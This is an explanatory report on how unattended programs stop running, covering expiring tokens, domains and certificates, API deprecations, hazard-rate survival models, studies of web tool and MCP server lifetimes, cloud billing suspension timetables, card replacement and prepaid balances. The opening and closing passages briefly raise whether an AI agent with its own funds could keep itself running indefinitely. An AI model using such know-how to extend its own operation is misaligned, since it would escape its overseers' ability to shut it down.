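# How abandoned automation stops: unpaid bills, changed interfaces and expired credentials

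## What a program needs in order to keep running unattended

Abandoned automation is software that still runs, or will run at its next scheduled time, although nobody maintains or watches it. Examples include a script that a former employee scheduled years ago, a hobbyist's forgotten social media bot, and a rented cloud machine that nobody switched off when its project ended. These programs need no attention from hour to hour, but somebody has to keep paying for the machine, the accounts have to stay open, and outside services have to keep responding in the form that the code expects. What stops these programs matters to the people who pay for them or rely on them, and lately also to anyone who wonders whether an AI agent with its own money could keep itself running indefinitely.

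Environmental decay is failure caused by changes around a program while its own code stays the same. Programmers usually call it software rot. Hinsen (2017), in *Sustainable software and reproducible research*, objects that this term places the fault in the code, when the code stops working because the foundations under it move, much as a house collapses in an earthquake. Hinsen describes scientific software as a stack of four layers, with operating systems and compilers at the bottom, then general scientific libraries, then discipline-specific tools, and scripts written for a single project at the top. A change in any lower layer can break the layers above it. The project scripts are the most exposed because almost nobody maintains them once the project is over, and a personal bot is in much the same position.

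### One bot and its seven dependencies

A hobbyist might write a small bot that publishes a daily weather report. At seven each morning, a rented server starts the program. The program fetches a forecast from a weather company, writes it to a page on the hobbyist's website, and posts a one-line version to a social network with a link to that page. After a few weeks, the hobbyist loses interest and stops checking on it.

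A dependency is anything outside a program that it needs in order to work. This bot has seven.

| Dependency | What it does for the bot | Who controls it | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server | Runs the program each morning | A hosting company | The company suspends it over an unpaid bill, retires the plan or closes |
| Payment card | Pays the recurring charges | The issuing bank and the owner | The card expires, the owner cancels it or the bank replaces it |
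| Domain name | Gives the web page its address | A registrar, which sells the name for a fixed term | The term runs out and nobody renews |
| TLS certificate (a dated file that proves a server's identity) | Lets browsers trust the page | A certificate authority | The end date passes with no replacement in place |
| Access token (a key that lets a program use an account) | Lets the program post | The social network and the account's owner | The token expires, or someone revokes it |
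| Weather API (application programming interface, the set of requests through which one program uses another) | Supplies the forecast | The weather company | The company withdraws it, alters it or starts to charge |
| Software libraries (ready-made code) | Handle web requests and text | Their maintainers | An update breaks the bot, or an old version no longer fits a newer system |

The hobbyist owns the code and very little else on this list.

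Even a small change to a weather API can stop an unattended program. According to OpenWeather's *How to transfer from One Call API 2.5*, the company closed version 2.5 of its One Call forecast service in June 2024 and invited users to move to version 3.0. The new version works in almost the same way and accepts the old access keys, but somebody had to change the address in the code and take out a separate subscription, which requires credit card details. The first 1,000 requests a day are free, so a bot that requests one forecast each morning would never have owed anything, but it would still have stopped without someone to make these changes.

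Unlike the rest of the list, the bot's libraries do not change if nobody updates the copies on its server. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 97 studies, defines a breaking change as a modification to a library's interface or behaviour that makes existing client code fail, and notes that users commonly keep using outdated versions. Leaving the libraries alone therefore protects the bot from such changes, at least until something else forces an upgrade. The hosting company may retire the old operating system, or the weather company may move to an interface that the old library cannot call. Software that connects a program to a weather service can lag behind the service even when people maintain it. For example, the OpenWeather component of Home Assistant, a home-automation program, supports version 3.0 of One Call but not version 4.0, which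 OpenWeather now promotes.

### What counts as environmental decay

A bot can stop for reasons other than environmental decay. If the hobbyist logs in and switches the server off, that is a deliberate shutdown, and the program would otherwise have carried on. A bug present from the start isn't decay either. Suppose the program writes a line to a log file every second and never trims it, so the disk fills in the fourteenth month. Nothing around the bot has changed, and the same code would fail at the same point on a fresh copy of the original server. A workable test for environmental decay is to restore the surroundings as they were on the first day, leave the code alone, and see whether the program runs. If it does, decay was the cause. OpenWeather's closure of version 2.5 counts as environmental decay under this test. The company closed it deliberately, but nobody there decided to stop this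 particular bot.

The cause of a failure can be hard to identify even when someone investigates. A user of Telegraf, a program that collects monitoring data, reported in an issue listed on Good First Issue that its weather component had begun to return authorisation errors with any valid configuration. The user blamed the closure of One Call 2.5, but the failing address appears to belong to a different OpenWeather product, the "Group By" service. OpenWeather's *How to transfer from BBOX and Group By endpoints to alternatives* gives 31 July 2025 as the end date for that service. The company had also said that closing One Call 2.5 would not affect its other services with "2.5" in their addresses. An abandoned program has no user to report its failure, which is one reason why counts of failures by cause are scarce.

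A program can keep running after its results have become wrong. One study in the review by Chen and colleagues classified 1,519 breaking changes in npm, the main collection of JavaScript libraries, and found that 68.1% altered what the code did without changing its interface. Such changes can occur without an error message. If the weather company switched its default units from Celsius to Fahrenheit, the bot would still post every morning, but every figure would be wrong. The arithmetic below therefore counts the bot as running only while it publishes a correct report, which is a stricter standard than whether its server is on.

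Pointers Gone Wild's *Code that Doesn't Rot* (2022) argues that a program is completely protected from decay only if its platform and every outside interface it uses are frozen. It gives the example of software for the Atari 2600 and the Super NES, consoles whose hardware will never change again. The hobbyist's weather bot cannot have that protection, because it has to fetch each day's weather from a supplier that can change its terms.

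### Fixed deadlines and random changes

Some of the things the bot needs expire on dates known from the start. The domain registration, the card and the certificate all have expiry dates, and the access token may have one too. If nobody renews anything, the bot stops on the earliest of those dates. For example, if the domain is good for a year, the card for three years, the certificate for 90 days and the token for 60 days, the bot stops on day 60.

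The 60-day token limit is a real rule, set out in Meta's *Long-Lived Access Tokens* for Threads, the company's text-posting network. Once a token is 24 hours old, the program can exchange it for one that lasts another 60 days, and it can do this any number of times, but it cannot refresh a token that has expired. A few lines of code that request a refresh every week would therefore keep postponing this deadline, and the certificate's would come next. On Mastodon, an open-source network, tokens do not expire automatically, according to Mastodon's *OAuth Tokens*. They end only when a user deletes them or the app revokes them. The same bot could thus have a token limit of two months or none, depending on where the hobbyist chose to post.

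Random changes have no date that the hobbyist could have written down at the start. A company might buy a competitor, reprice its product or tidy up an interface. Often it first issues a deprecation, a notice that an interface or version will go away, usually on a stated day. The notice turns a random change into a deadline for an attentive owner, but an abandoned bot has nobody to read it. The stated day is not always reliable either. Apple gives 31 March 2023 as the end of support for the API of Dark Sky, a weather service it had bought. DAKboard's *Apple Weather Replacing Dark Sky; Free Shipping in the US* records that the service faltered on 22 March and that the company, which makes a household display screen, moved its customers to other sources that day. Many changes come with no notice. One study that Chen and colleagues cite found that 1,211 of 3,075 web APIs had removed an address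 without deprecating it first.

A random change can also impose a new deadline. In February 2026 X, formerly Twitter, ended free use of its API for most people and moved active users of the free plan to pay-per-use pricing with a single $10 voucher, as *X shifts API to Pay-Per-Use; free plan effectively discontinued* (2026) reported. Czuryszkiewicz (2026) lists the August rates as $0.015 for a plain post and $0.200 for a post containing a link. At those rates the voucher would keep the weather bot posting for 50 days, or about 22 months if the hobbyist had left out the link. A WordPress forum user, wpsi1, learned of the new pricing only after their automatic posting tool had stopped posting and was returning errors about missing credits.

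### How several small risks add up

For random changes, the useful quantity is the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that something still working stops working. If a dependency has a constant hazard rate h, it survives a very short interval dt with probability 1 − h × dt. To survive a longer time t, it has to survive every short interval within t. Multiplying the probabilities for those intervals gives a survival chance of exp(−h × t), where exp is the exponential function.

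The bot needs all of its dependencies at once, and the first fatal change ends it. Reliability engineers call this arrangement a series system. NIST's *How can you evaluate reliability from the "bottom-up"*, part of a handbook from the US standards institute, states the two assumptions behind the model: the parts fail independently of one another, and the first failure brings down the whole. Under those assumptions the survival chances multiply, so the hazard rates add:

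S(t) = exp(−(h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) × t)

S(t) is the chance that the bot is still running at time t. The bot's average life is 1 divided by the sum of the rates, according to Auburn University's *Dynamic Models*.

Suppose, for illustration, that five of the dependencies (the server, the domain, the weather API, the social network's interface and the libraries) each have a 10% chance per year of a change that stops the bot. This corresponds to a hazard rate of about 0.105 per year for each dependency. The chance that the bot keeps running is 0.9⁵, or 59%, over one year and 0.9²⁵, or about 7%, over five years. Such bots would last 1.9 years on average, and half would stop within roughly sixteen months. The bot would probably stop within two years, even though each dependency could fairly be called reliable.

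The 10% rate is invented, and measured lifetimes of online services are a better guide. The count of 1,211 APIs out of 3,075 cannot be used to check the rate, because it is not a yearly figure and most programs use only a few of an API's addresses. Real hazard rates may also rise or fall with age, which would make the exponential curve wrong, although NIST notes that multiplying the survival chances remains valid for any distribution of lifetimes.

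Either a deadline or a random change can stop a program, depending on which comes first. Suppose the hobbyist paid for three years of hosting in advance and nobody will renew it. The survival curve then follows the formula for three years and drops to zero. Just before the drop it stands at 0.9¹⁵, or 21%, so about four bots in five would stop for some other reason before the hosting ran out. If the prepaid term were only three months, nearly all of them would run until the hosting expired. The share of programs that stop because of unpaid bills therefore depends on how soon the bills fall due as well as on how often people neglect them.

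### When one card pays for three services

The independence assumption is the weakest part of this calculation. Suppose a single card pays for the server, the domain and the weather subscription. If the bank replaces the card and nobody enters the new number, the next charge for each will fail. Nuclear engineers have studied this problem closely because a shared fault can disable both a pump and its backup. IAEA's *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992) defines common cause failures as multiple failures of components from shared root causes.

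If the whole 10% yearly risk to those three services comes from the card, they add one risk instead of three. The bot's chance of lasting five years is then 21%, compared with 7% if the risks are treated as independent.

With backups, ignoring shared causes of failure overestimates reliability instead. NIST gives the example of a space probe whose computer has a 45% chance of surviving a two-year mission. A spare that switches on when the first computer fails raises the chance to 81%. A standby server with a second hosting company would give a hobbyist some of that gain by protecting against hardware faults or a closed data centre. But if the same card pays for both servers, the second gives no protection when the card stops working. The IAEA advises analysts to model such shared mechanisms explicitly wherever they can. For the bot, that means giving the card its own hazard rate and excluding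 card failures from the rates for the services it pays for.

Somebody has to maintain each of the seven dependencies, and the work differs for each. A few lines of code can refresh a Threads token every week for as long as the server runs, but nothing in the bot could have taken out OpenWeather's new subscription or entered a new card number. Whether an AI agent could do so is a separate question. How long ordinary abandoned automation lasts depends on which of these endings need a human to prevent them.

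## How long unattended online services last

The best measurements of how long small online services last come from scientific web tools, programs that research groups put on public web pages so that other scientists can analyse their own data. Unlike most hobbyists' bots, these tools are described in journal papers, so each has a known address and starting date, and anyone can check years later whether it still responds.

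Kern, Fehlmann and Keller (2020), in *On the lifetime of bioinformatics web services*, checked 2,396 tools every day for 133 days, starting in April 2020. About 90% of the tools published in 2019 and 2020 were reachable, compared with about 50% of those from 2010. Of all the tools, 31% responded every day, 48.4% on some days and 20.6% never. Among those that responded only on some days, the median outage lasted one day, so a single check would have counted many working tools as defunct.

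### From a half-life to a yearly risk

Kern and colleagues put the half-life of tools, the time by which half of them have gone, at ten years. If the hazard rate h were constant, exp(−10h) would equal 0.5, so h would be ln 2 ÷ 10, or about 0.07 per year. At that rate, a tool would last 14 years on average. The weather bot, with its five invented risks of 10% a year, lasted 1.9 years. Five dependencies would produce the measured rate if each had a yearly risk of only about 1.4%. The tools probably relied on fewer outside suppliers than the bot does, and many had someone to repair them.

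The constant rate doesn't quite fit the data, because Kern and colleagues found an almost straight decline. At a constant rate, the same share of surviving tools would disappear every year, so yearly losses would shrink from 6.7 of every 100 original tools in the first year to 3.6 in the tenth. A line through 90% survival at one year and 50% at ten years means losing about 4.4 of the original 100 every year. Since fewer tools remain each year, the risk to each survivor rises.

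| Years since publication | Still working, constant 7% hazard | Still working, straight line | Yearly risk on the straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 90% | 4.9% |
| 5 | 71% | 72% | 6.2% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% | 8.9% |
| 18 | 29% | 14% | 31% |

The two curves stay within about three points of each other from the first year to the tenth, so either will do for rough estimates, but they separate later. *Beyond blast* summarises a 2015 finding by Attwood and colleagues that over 60% of the databases in one catalogue were dead after 18 years. Somewhat under 40% had therefore survived, many more than the straight line would leave. Databases differ from analysis tools, but the comparison is a reason not to extend the line far beyond the ten years that Kern and colleagues covered.

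The rising risk may also be partly an artefact of the study's method. Kern and colleagues compared tools of different ages at one moment instead of following the 2010 tools from their first day, and the older tools may have been built to lower standards. They also excluded 185 tools whose addresses had changed without a new paper announcing the move. Most of these were from the earlier years, so excluding them could make old tools look more fragile than they were.

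An earlier survey suggests that failures cluster at certain ages. Ősz, Pongor and colleagues (2017), in *A snapshot of 3649 Web-based services published between 1994 and 2017*, found that 95% of services in their second year were working but only 84% of those in their third, with another marked drop after the sixth year. The two journals that published more than half of these services require authors to maintain them for two years. The first drop comes as that obligation ends, which fits the idea that services fail when people stop looking after them. However, this survey too compared different groups of services.

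Ősz and colleagues calculated a half-life of 10.39 years, very close to the later figure, but they applied the constant-hazard formula to services that were at most about five years old, so they had not seen half of any group fail. Other studies of online material from scientific papers found similar figures. Hennessey (2014), in *Availability and Preservation of Scholarly Digital Resources*, found a median lifespan of 9.3 years for web pages, and *Dead Science* (2019) reports that most resources linked in biomedical articles disappear within eight years.

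### Writing to the owners of broken tools

Two weeks into their study, Kern and colleagues asked for repairs to the 47 tools from 2019 and 2020 that had not worked once since monitoring began. They emailed the corresponding author of each tool's paper, and 57.4% replied, all but three of them on the same day. Fourteen tools were working again one day after the emails went out, and 51.1% eventually came back, which is 24 tools, although the paper's discussion gives the number as 20. A few of the restored tools had failed again by the end of the study.

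For about half of these tools, somebody still had the access and skill to repair the fault. When a tool has been offline for at least two weeks and comes back the day after an email, its owner most likely had not noticed the failure or had not thought it urgent. Lack of attention allowed a fault that might have lasted an afternoon to continue for weeks, though it did not cause the fault. Without the email, the fault might have continued for good. In the series model of the weather bot, the first failure is final, which is accurate only for a program that nobody watches.

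The experiment had no comparison group of broken tools whose owners received no email, so some of the 24 might have come back anyway. Kern and colleagues thought it likely that a substantial fraction would have stayed offline for longer without the emails. The tools were also very young, and their authors were easy to find. For *Persistence and Availability of Web Services in Computational Biology* (2011), Schultheiss, Münch and colleagues tried to email authors about 913 papers that were up to about seven years old, and more than 100 of the addresses no longer worked. The 42.6% of owners who never answered in the rescue experiment are its closest match to abandoned automation.

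### Earlier surveys and newer services

The three best-known earlier surveys give failure rates that look hard to reconcile. *Computational Biology Resources Lack Persistence and Usability* (Veretnik, Fink and Bourne, 2008) found that 14% of tools published four years earlier were inactive, which corresponds to a constant hazard rate of about 3.8% a year. Schultheiss and colleagues examined 927 services from 2003 to 2009 and found no trace of a working page for only 9%. According to Kern and colleagues, *Use it or lose it* (Wren and colleagues, 2017) reported that about 27% of web server addresses had decayed since publication.

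Much of the difference comes from what each group counted as dead. Schultheiss and colleagues found only 72% of their services at the published address, but they also counted as alive the 19% they found at new addresses by following redirects or searching for the name. If the moved services are counted as dead, the share rises to 28%, close to Wren's 27% and the 25.7% that Kern and colleagues could not reach on their first day. The agreement is partly luck, because the samples differ in age. The moved services are poor stand-ins for abandoned programs, since a service that has moved usually had somebody to move it.

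More recent data on scientific tools are scarce. *What are microsatellites and how to choose the best tool* reports attempts in 2023 and 2024 to open 74 programs that search for short repeated stretches of DNA. Forty-two still worked, including only 16 of the 37 covered by earlier review articles. The sample is small and mixes tools of different ages, so it does not give a yearly failure rate.

The newest measurements cover servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Many developers run small public MCP servers, which resemble a hobbyist's bot more than a university database does. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,869 of these servers every week for three months. The share available fell from 72.7% in the first week to 52.0% in the twelfth. At that pace, half of the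 available servers would be gone in a little over five months, compared with ten years for the scientific tools.

A single later check can greatly exaggerate such losses. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a security study, reports that 193 of 464 MCP servers were unreachable about three days after an earlier run had confirmed them. It attributes much of this to short-lived deployments on shared hosting platforms, but two visits are too few to distinguish a server that has closed from one that is temporarily down. In *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (2026), Wang, Zhu and colleagues visited 1,000 registered addresses on 24 October and again on 24 November 2026. The number they could not reach rose from 40 to 119, although six of the original 40 were responding again by the second visit. Forty-seven of the November failures were at a single host, where secure connections failed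 for all of them, so these may amount to one event, as with the shared payment card. Without that host, the number rose only to 72.

Ordinary web pages show a similar spread. *Some URLs Are Immortal, Most Are Ephemeral* (Garg, Alam and colleagues, 2024) sampled 27.3 million addresses from the Internet Archive's collection and found that only 35.3% still led to a live page in 2023. Among pages that had died, the half-life was nine years for a site's front page and one year for deeper pages. These half-lives exclude pages that were still alive, so they understate how long pages last. The bias is worst for recent pages, because a page from 2019 that was dead by 2023 can have lasted only a few years.

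### How far the figures apply to abandoned programs

The scientific tools are an imperfect guide to abandoned automation, mainly because many were not abandoned. The 48.4% that worked on some days but not others include many that failed and recovered. Sometimes a network fault clears by itself, but often a person has to restart something, and an unattended program has nobody to do that.

Of the tools that worked at least once during the 133 days, 39% had no outage. If every outage had been permanent, the other 61% would have stopped for good in that period, which implies a hazard rate of roughly 2.6 per year and an average life of under five months. Real unattended tools would last much longer, because many outages end without help, but the study doesn't show how many. The true rate for abandoned programs could also be below 7%, because that figure includes tools that their owners retired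 on purpose.

The bills also differ, as research institutions hosted 71.6% of the tools that Kern and colleagues examined and commercial cloud services only 13.8%. A tool on a university machine probably has no personal payment card behind it and no domain name of its own to renew, so it avoids two of the deadlines that could stop the weather bot. Kern and colleagues found similar availability for both kinds of hosting. This is evidence against unpaid bills as a leading cause of failure among these tools, but it is weak because a research group with a cloud account normally has somebody monitoring it. The balance may also be changing, as *The 23rd annual Nucleic Acids Research Web Server Issue 2025* (2025), an editorial in the field's main journal for such tools, notes a trend towards cloud-based services.

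A service's web page can still load after the program behind it has stopped working. Kern and colleagues counted a tool as available if its main page appeared, so they describe their results as an upper limit. Schultheiss and colleagues tried to run each service. They confirmed that 45% worked and found that 13% had a live page but did not do what they should. They could not fairly test another 33%, for example because those services came without sample data. Among the services with a live page that they could test, more than one in five was broken. If a tool must produce correct output to count as working, as with the weather bot, the half-life of these tools must be shorter than ten years.

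### Why the services stopped

Kern and colleagues set out to explain why servers decay, but they offer only warning signs and advice. Only 45.6% of the tools with a numerical address instead of a domain name were still reachable, and only 54.1% of those running from a personal directory. Both arrangements suggest that nobody had prepared the tool to keep running after its author left the job. The paper recommends keeping all libraries at fixed versions, packaging the program together with its software environment, and keeping its certificates valid, which points towards environmental decay. It warns that tools written in Python and R are especially vulnerable to unrequested library updates. The owners who answered the rescue emails also gave reasons for their outages, but the paper reports only that all but one were unrelated to the COVID-19 pandemic.

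The earlier researchers looked for causes in staffing and money. Veretnik and colleagues speculated that funding had run out, that the people responsible had left, or that the field had moved on to something newer. Schultheiss and colleagues asked the services' authors and received 274 replies. For 24% of the services, the authors said that nobody would maintain them after the original developers left. Students and researchers on temporary contracts built most of the services (the paper gives the share as 58% in one place and 78% in another). These answers explain why nobody would be there to fix a fault, but they don't identify what the fault was.

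An error message alone cannot establish why a service failed. Liu and colleagues attribute the decline in MCP servers mainly to two errors, "Bad Request" at 18.9% and "Internal Server Error" at 16.7%, and explain both as the result of compatibility conflicts as the software changed. They do not make clear what total these percentages refer to. An incompatible library can cause an internal server error, but so can a full disk or a missing password.

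Unpaid renewals may explain some dead web pages. In June 2023, 45% of the addresses that Garg and colleagues sampled were dead. Addresses whose domains the domain name system could no longer find made up 22% of the whole sample, or roughly half of the dead pages. Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) treats such failures as a sign that many of the domains were no longer registered. The data don't show whether owners forgot to renew or let the domains lapse because they had finished with the sites.

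None of these surveys counts abandoned bots or cloud workloads by cause of failure. A study of scientific workflows built with the program Taverna sorted broken workflows by cause, but those workflows ran only when a user started them. Counts of comatose servers, which are powered on but have shown no activity for six months or more, exclude machines that have stopped.

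## What happens when the bill is not paid

In a payment lapse, a paid service ends because a charge fails and nobody corrects it. Hosting companies publish what they do when customers don't pay, so this process is easier to follow step by step than most of the other ways an abandoned program can stop. Their rules show how long a program can keep running after the last successful payment, but not how many abandoned programs stop this way.

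### From a declined card to deleted data

Suppose the card behind the weather bot's server expires at the end of March. On 1 April the hosting company tries to charge it for March, and the bank declines. DigitalOcean, for example, then tries any other card on file, according to its *Late Payments*. If those fail too, it emails the owner and blocks the account from creating new machines, but the existing ones keep running. If the debt remains, it sends another email and powers the machines down. Eventually it may delete them.

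The bot therefore keeps running after the failed charge and stops at suspension. Companies that sell subscriptions usually retry the card several times before suspending service. The payment company Stripe makes up to eight attempts within two weeks by default for new business accounts, according to its *Automate payment retries*. Paddle, another payment company, tries up to seven times over 30 days and then cancels the subscription. Retries help if a customer was briefly short of money, but charges to a closed bank account will fail every time.

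The warnings only work if they reach someone who can pay the bill. According to Microsoft's *Resolve past due balance for your pay-as-you-go Azure subscription*, the company sends emails and shows a red banner in the control panel of Azure, its cloud service. Only the account's administrator can pay the bill there. If that person has left, a colleague who learns of the problem still can't pay.

One failed payment can also stop many programs. Google Cloud's *Resolve Cloud Billing issues* warns that suspending a billing account stops every service in every project linked to it. At Microsoft, a customer with several overdue subscriptions on the same card has to pay for all of them at once, so keeping one useful program means paying for the forgotten ones too.

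Providers differ in how long they wait before each step. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, updated its rules in March 2026. Wasabi's *Pay-Go Delinquency Timing* gives a day-by-day timetable for a storage service, and Alibaba Cloud's *Overdue payments* sets out a much shorter one for a single data service.

| Provider | Before suspension | At suspension | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | No fixed period | The customer has 30 days to pay before AWS closes the account | Closure becomes permanent 60 days later, and AWS deletes the contents |
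| Microsoft (Azure) | Emails and a banner | Services become unavailable | 90 days after the service ends |
| Google Cloud | Possible limits on use | All services in all linked projects stop | Some resources may go after a "protracted period" |
| DigitalOcean | Existing machines keep running | Machines power down | Possible, with no published date |
| Wasabi | Full access to day 30, no uploads from day 31 | No access from day 61 | Pending from day 90 |
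| Alibaba Cloud (one service) | One day of normal service | The service goes offline | After seven days overdue |

On Wasabi's timetable, a program that saves a new file every day would fail on day 31, whereas one that only reads old files could continue until day 61. Other companies' dates are less certain than they look. Microsoft's *Azure subscription states* gives a range of 1 to 90 days before deletion, depending on the subscription type. AWS's *My account is suspended, and I want to regain access*, an undated and apparently older page, gives 90 days before closure and 150 before termination, so a customer relying on it could lose data two months earlier than expected. DigitalOcean used to give 14 days between suspension and deletion but no longer publishes a figure.

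Because Google doesn't state a number, customers' own accounts are more useful than usual. In the thread *My VM was deleted by system due to delay payment about 30days*, one customer complains about a lost machine. Another describes several suspensions over the years, when one card had failed and the backup had expired. That customer read the notices, paid, and found everything still in place. Both cards could also fail on an abandoned program's account, with nobody there to read the notices.

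Paying the overdue bill doesn't always restart the program. AWS restores services automatically within minutes if the customer pays in full by credit card, and Microsoft says most Azure resources resume without further action. But DigitalOcean customers have to turn their machines back on by hand, and Google Cloud users may need to do the same. If a company's accounts department pays an old bill without knowing what it was for, the program could remain off.

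In a comment below AWS's instructions, a user describes starting several cloud services while studying for an AWS exam, then quitting the course and forgetting to shut them down. The bill went unpaid, and AWS eventually suspended the account. A few years later, the user tried to get back into the account for a new project and could not. The user doesn't say how long the services ran before the suspension.

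### How a domain name lapses

Domain names follow more uniform rules. Registrars sell names under generic endings such as .com for terms of one to ten years, and ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system, sets minimum standards for these registrars. ICANN's *Expired Registration Recovery Policy* requires them to send reminders about a month and about a week before the term ends. If nobody has renewed the name and the registrar has not deleted it, the registrar must send a third notice within five days after expiry.

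When a domain name expires, the registrar may delete it immediately or allow a grace period of up to 45 days for ordinary renewal, according to ICANN's *Domain Name Renewal Complaint* (2017). Deletion starts a 30-day redemption period, in which the name doesn't work but the owner can still recover it, often for a fee. Anyone can register it five days after that period ends, which is 35 to 80 days after the name expired. The registrar may instead auction an unrenewed name after the grace period or keep it for itself (Gutterman, *Do You Have a Domain Name?*, 2018).

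A website can stay reachable for part of this time. If the registrar waits at least eight days after expiry before deleting the name, it must disconnect the name for at least the last eight days in which the owner can renew. In ICANN's example, a name expires on 1 October and the registrar deletes it on 20 October, so the disconnection must begin by 12 October and the site could work normally until then. With a full 45-day grace period, the site could work for about 37 days after expiry.

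The disconnection is partly a warning to anyone who still uses the site. An owner whose email address uses the expired domain loses the mailbox along with the website, and so can't read notices sent there. ICANN therefore suggests a second contact address on another domain. Neither the disconnection nor a second address helps if the owner no longer cares about the site or can't be found.

Gutterman notes that most registrars offer automatic renewal, but that the owner has to keep the payment details up to date. The registration then depends on a working card instead of ending on a known date. A monthly server charge will reveal a card that no longer works within weeks, but several cards could expire before a ten-year domain registration comes up for renewal.

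### What happens to forgotten subscriptions when a card is replaced

Consumer subscriptions provide the best measurements of how a change of card ends payments. In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) used records from a large US card network between August 2017 and December 2021. They chose ten services with many subscribers, in categories including entertainment, security and newspapers, and followed customers whose banks replaced their cards 6, 12 or 18 months after they subscribed.

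Card replacement is a natural experiment because it usually has little to do with whether someone still wants a newspaper. Banks replace cards that have expired or been lost or stolen. A customer who does nothing keeps paying until the card is replaced, then loses the subscription because the merchant normally needs the new card details.

The final sample contained 635,021 account-service pairs. The services lost on average about 2 of every 100 original subscribers in an ordinary month, but about 8 in each month of a two-month window around the card replacement. Einav and colleagues regard this fourfold difference as an understatement because the records didn't show exactly which month the new card took over. If all the extra losses fell in one of the two months, that month's loss would have been about 14 of every 100. One service lost more than 30% of its subscribers around the replacement.

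Some customers could have moved their subscriptions to another card, and the data would have recorded this as a cancellation. Einav and colleagues could not link one person's accounts, but they checked whether people kept using the account for everyday shopping. Apart from the two months around the replacement, the number of grocery purchases was the same before and after, and the number of fuel purchases fell by only 0.18%, so widespread switching between cards looks unlikely. About a fifth of the accounts that stopped paying for two months or more later returned to the service within the study period.

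To estimate how much revenue came from customers who would otherwise have left, Einav and colleagues built two models. Both give each customer a monthly net value v, which is what the service is worth to that customer minus its price. It changes over time according to

v(t) = ρ × v(t − 1) + ε(t)

where ρ sets how much of last month's value carries over and ε is a random change. In the inattention model, a customer considers the subscription in a given month with probability λ, and cancels if v is negative. When the card changes, everyone considers it. In the switching-cost model, customers always pay attention, but cancelling takes effort worth κ, so they cancel only if v falls below −κ. A card replacement reverses the effort. Customers now have to act in order to stay, and do so only if v is greater than κ.

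The estimates of λ average 0.18, which means a customer makes an active decision about once every five and a half months. For the service with the least attentive customers, λ is 0.045, or about one decision every 22 months. Compared with full attention, inattention raises sellers' revenue by 87% on average, and by 14% to 230% across the ten services. The switching-cost model gives an average increase of 120% compared with subscriptions that end each month unless the customer renews them. The paper therefore summarizes the effect of these frictions as a rough doubling of revenue. The calculation holds the original group of subscribers fixed, so the true effect would be smaller if people foresaw their own neglect and signed up less often.

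Einav and colleagues simulated ten years of subscriptions in which no card was replaced. Among people who would have cancelled at some point if they had paid full attention, the average subscription lasted 34 months when they were inattentive and 13 months when they were fully attentive. Many forgotten subscriptions end when the card is replaced, but the customer may pay for years before then.

A forgotten cloud server should behave in a broadly similar way, but the sizes of these effects don't carry over because the study covered consumer subscriptions, not cloud accounts, and excluded business and prepaid cards. A streaming customer who loses access may notice that evening and enter the new card number. Nobody is waiting for an abandoned program, so a lapse in payment is more likely to be permanent. The study also included only accounts with at least one purchase in each of 25 months, so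 it omits people who died, changed banks or stopped using the card, which are circumstances in which many programs lose their owners.

### Services that pass on the new card number

Card networks have built systems that prevent many payments from failing when a card is replaced. The bank that issues the new card can send its number and expiry date to the network. Visa explains that the merchant, or the company that handles its payments, requests the latest details before the next charge. The charge then succeeds even if the customer never contacts the merchant.

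Through these card updaters, Stripe can automatically update most American Express, Visa, Mastercard and Discover cards issued in the United States, according to its *How cards work*, but coverage elsewhere varies by country. According to Dollar Bank's *Mastercard Automatic Billing Updater (ABU)*, Mastercard's service dates to October 2017, and Mastercard requires it for all consumer and business cards. A credit union's terms in Law Insider's *Account Updater Service* describe a similar requirement from Visa.

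Not all merchants take part in automatic billing updates, and cardholders can decline the service, according to First National Bank Alaska's *How do I opt out of the Automatic Billing Updater service?* Mastercard has given merchants a financial reason to use it. Under the rules in TabaPay's *Upcoming Billing Change*, a fee applies to a recurring charge made with old card details if new ones have been available for at least ten days. The number of recurring charges that updaters keep from failing is much less clear than the number of cards they cover.

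All ten services in the subscription study lost customers sharply when cards changed, even though automatic card updaters already existed, so many replacements must still have interrupted payment. When Einav and colleagues tested a version of their model in which some merchants updated cards automatically, their estimates of attention hardly changed and the estimated effect on revenue grew.

An abandoned program could stay funded much longer if the merchant uses an updater. FF News quotes a Stripe executive's figure that 40% of cardholders replaced a card within a year. The figure comes from publicity for an updater, and it would be too high for any one card because some people have several. If a card did have a 40% chance of replacement each year and every replacement ended the payments, only 8% of programs would still be funded after five years. If an updater kept nine out of ten of those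 payments going, a rate invented for illustration, the yearly risk would fall to 4% and 82% of programs would still be funded after five years.

Updaters don't distinguish between payments a customer wants and payments the customer hoped had ended. American Banker's *Fraud charges hit replacement cards, frustrating consumers* describes Chase customers who found unauthorised charges reappearing on their new cards. If the customer closes the card account, the updater tells merchants that the card is no longer valid, according to First National Bank Alaska. As updaters spread, card expiry should stop fewer abandoned programs, and closed or empty accounts should stop them more reliably than expiry does.

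### Company accounts, prepaid balances and free plans

A program billed to a company account can keep running after the person who created it has left. The accounts department may see only one large cloud bill covering hundreds of machines, and as long as the company pays that bill, it also pays for the program.

On Google Cloud, a link to a billing account can protect an abandoned program from deletion. According to Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines*, the company immediately marks a project without an owner for deletion unless an exception applies, such as a link to a billing account, ownership by an organisation, or API activity in the project's logs. A former employee's program could meet all three. A hobbyist's project has less protection, because when someone deletes their Google account, Google Cloud also deletes any projects that they alone owned and that belonged to no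 organisation.

Prepaid balances set a firmer limit. A program that costs $5 a month can run for a year on $60, whatever happens to the owner's card. Some credit expires before it is spent. Google's prepaid credits for its Gemini AI models last one year from purchase, and they become unusable earlier if Google suspends the main billing account. DigitalOcean's *How to Pay Your Bill* describes a non-expiring prepaid balance for hosted AI agents, which need either money in that balance or promotional credits. Someone has to refill the balance, unless the agent has funds of its own. Google also offers automatic top-ups, which make a prepaid program depend on a card again by charging it whenever the balance falls below a chosen amount.

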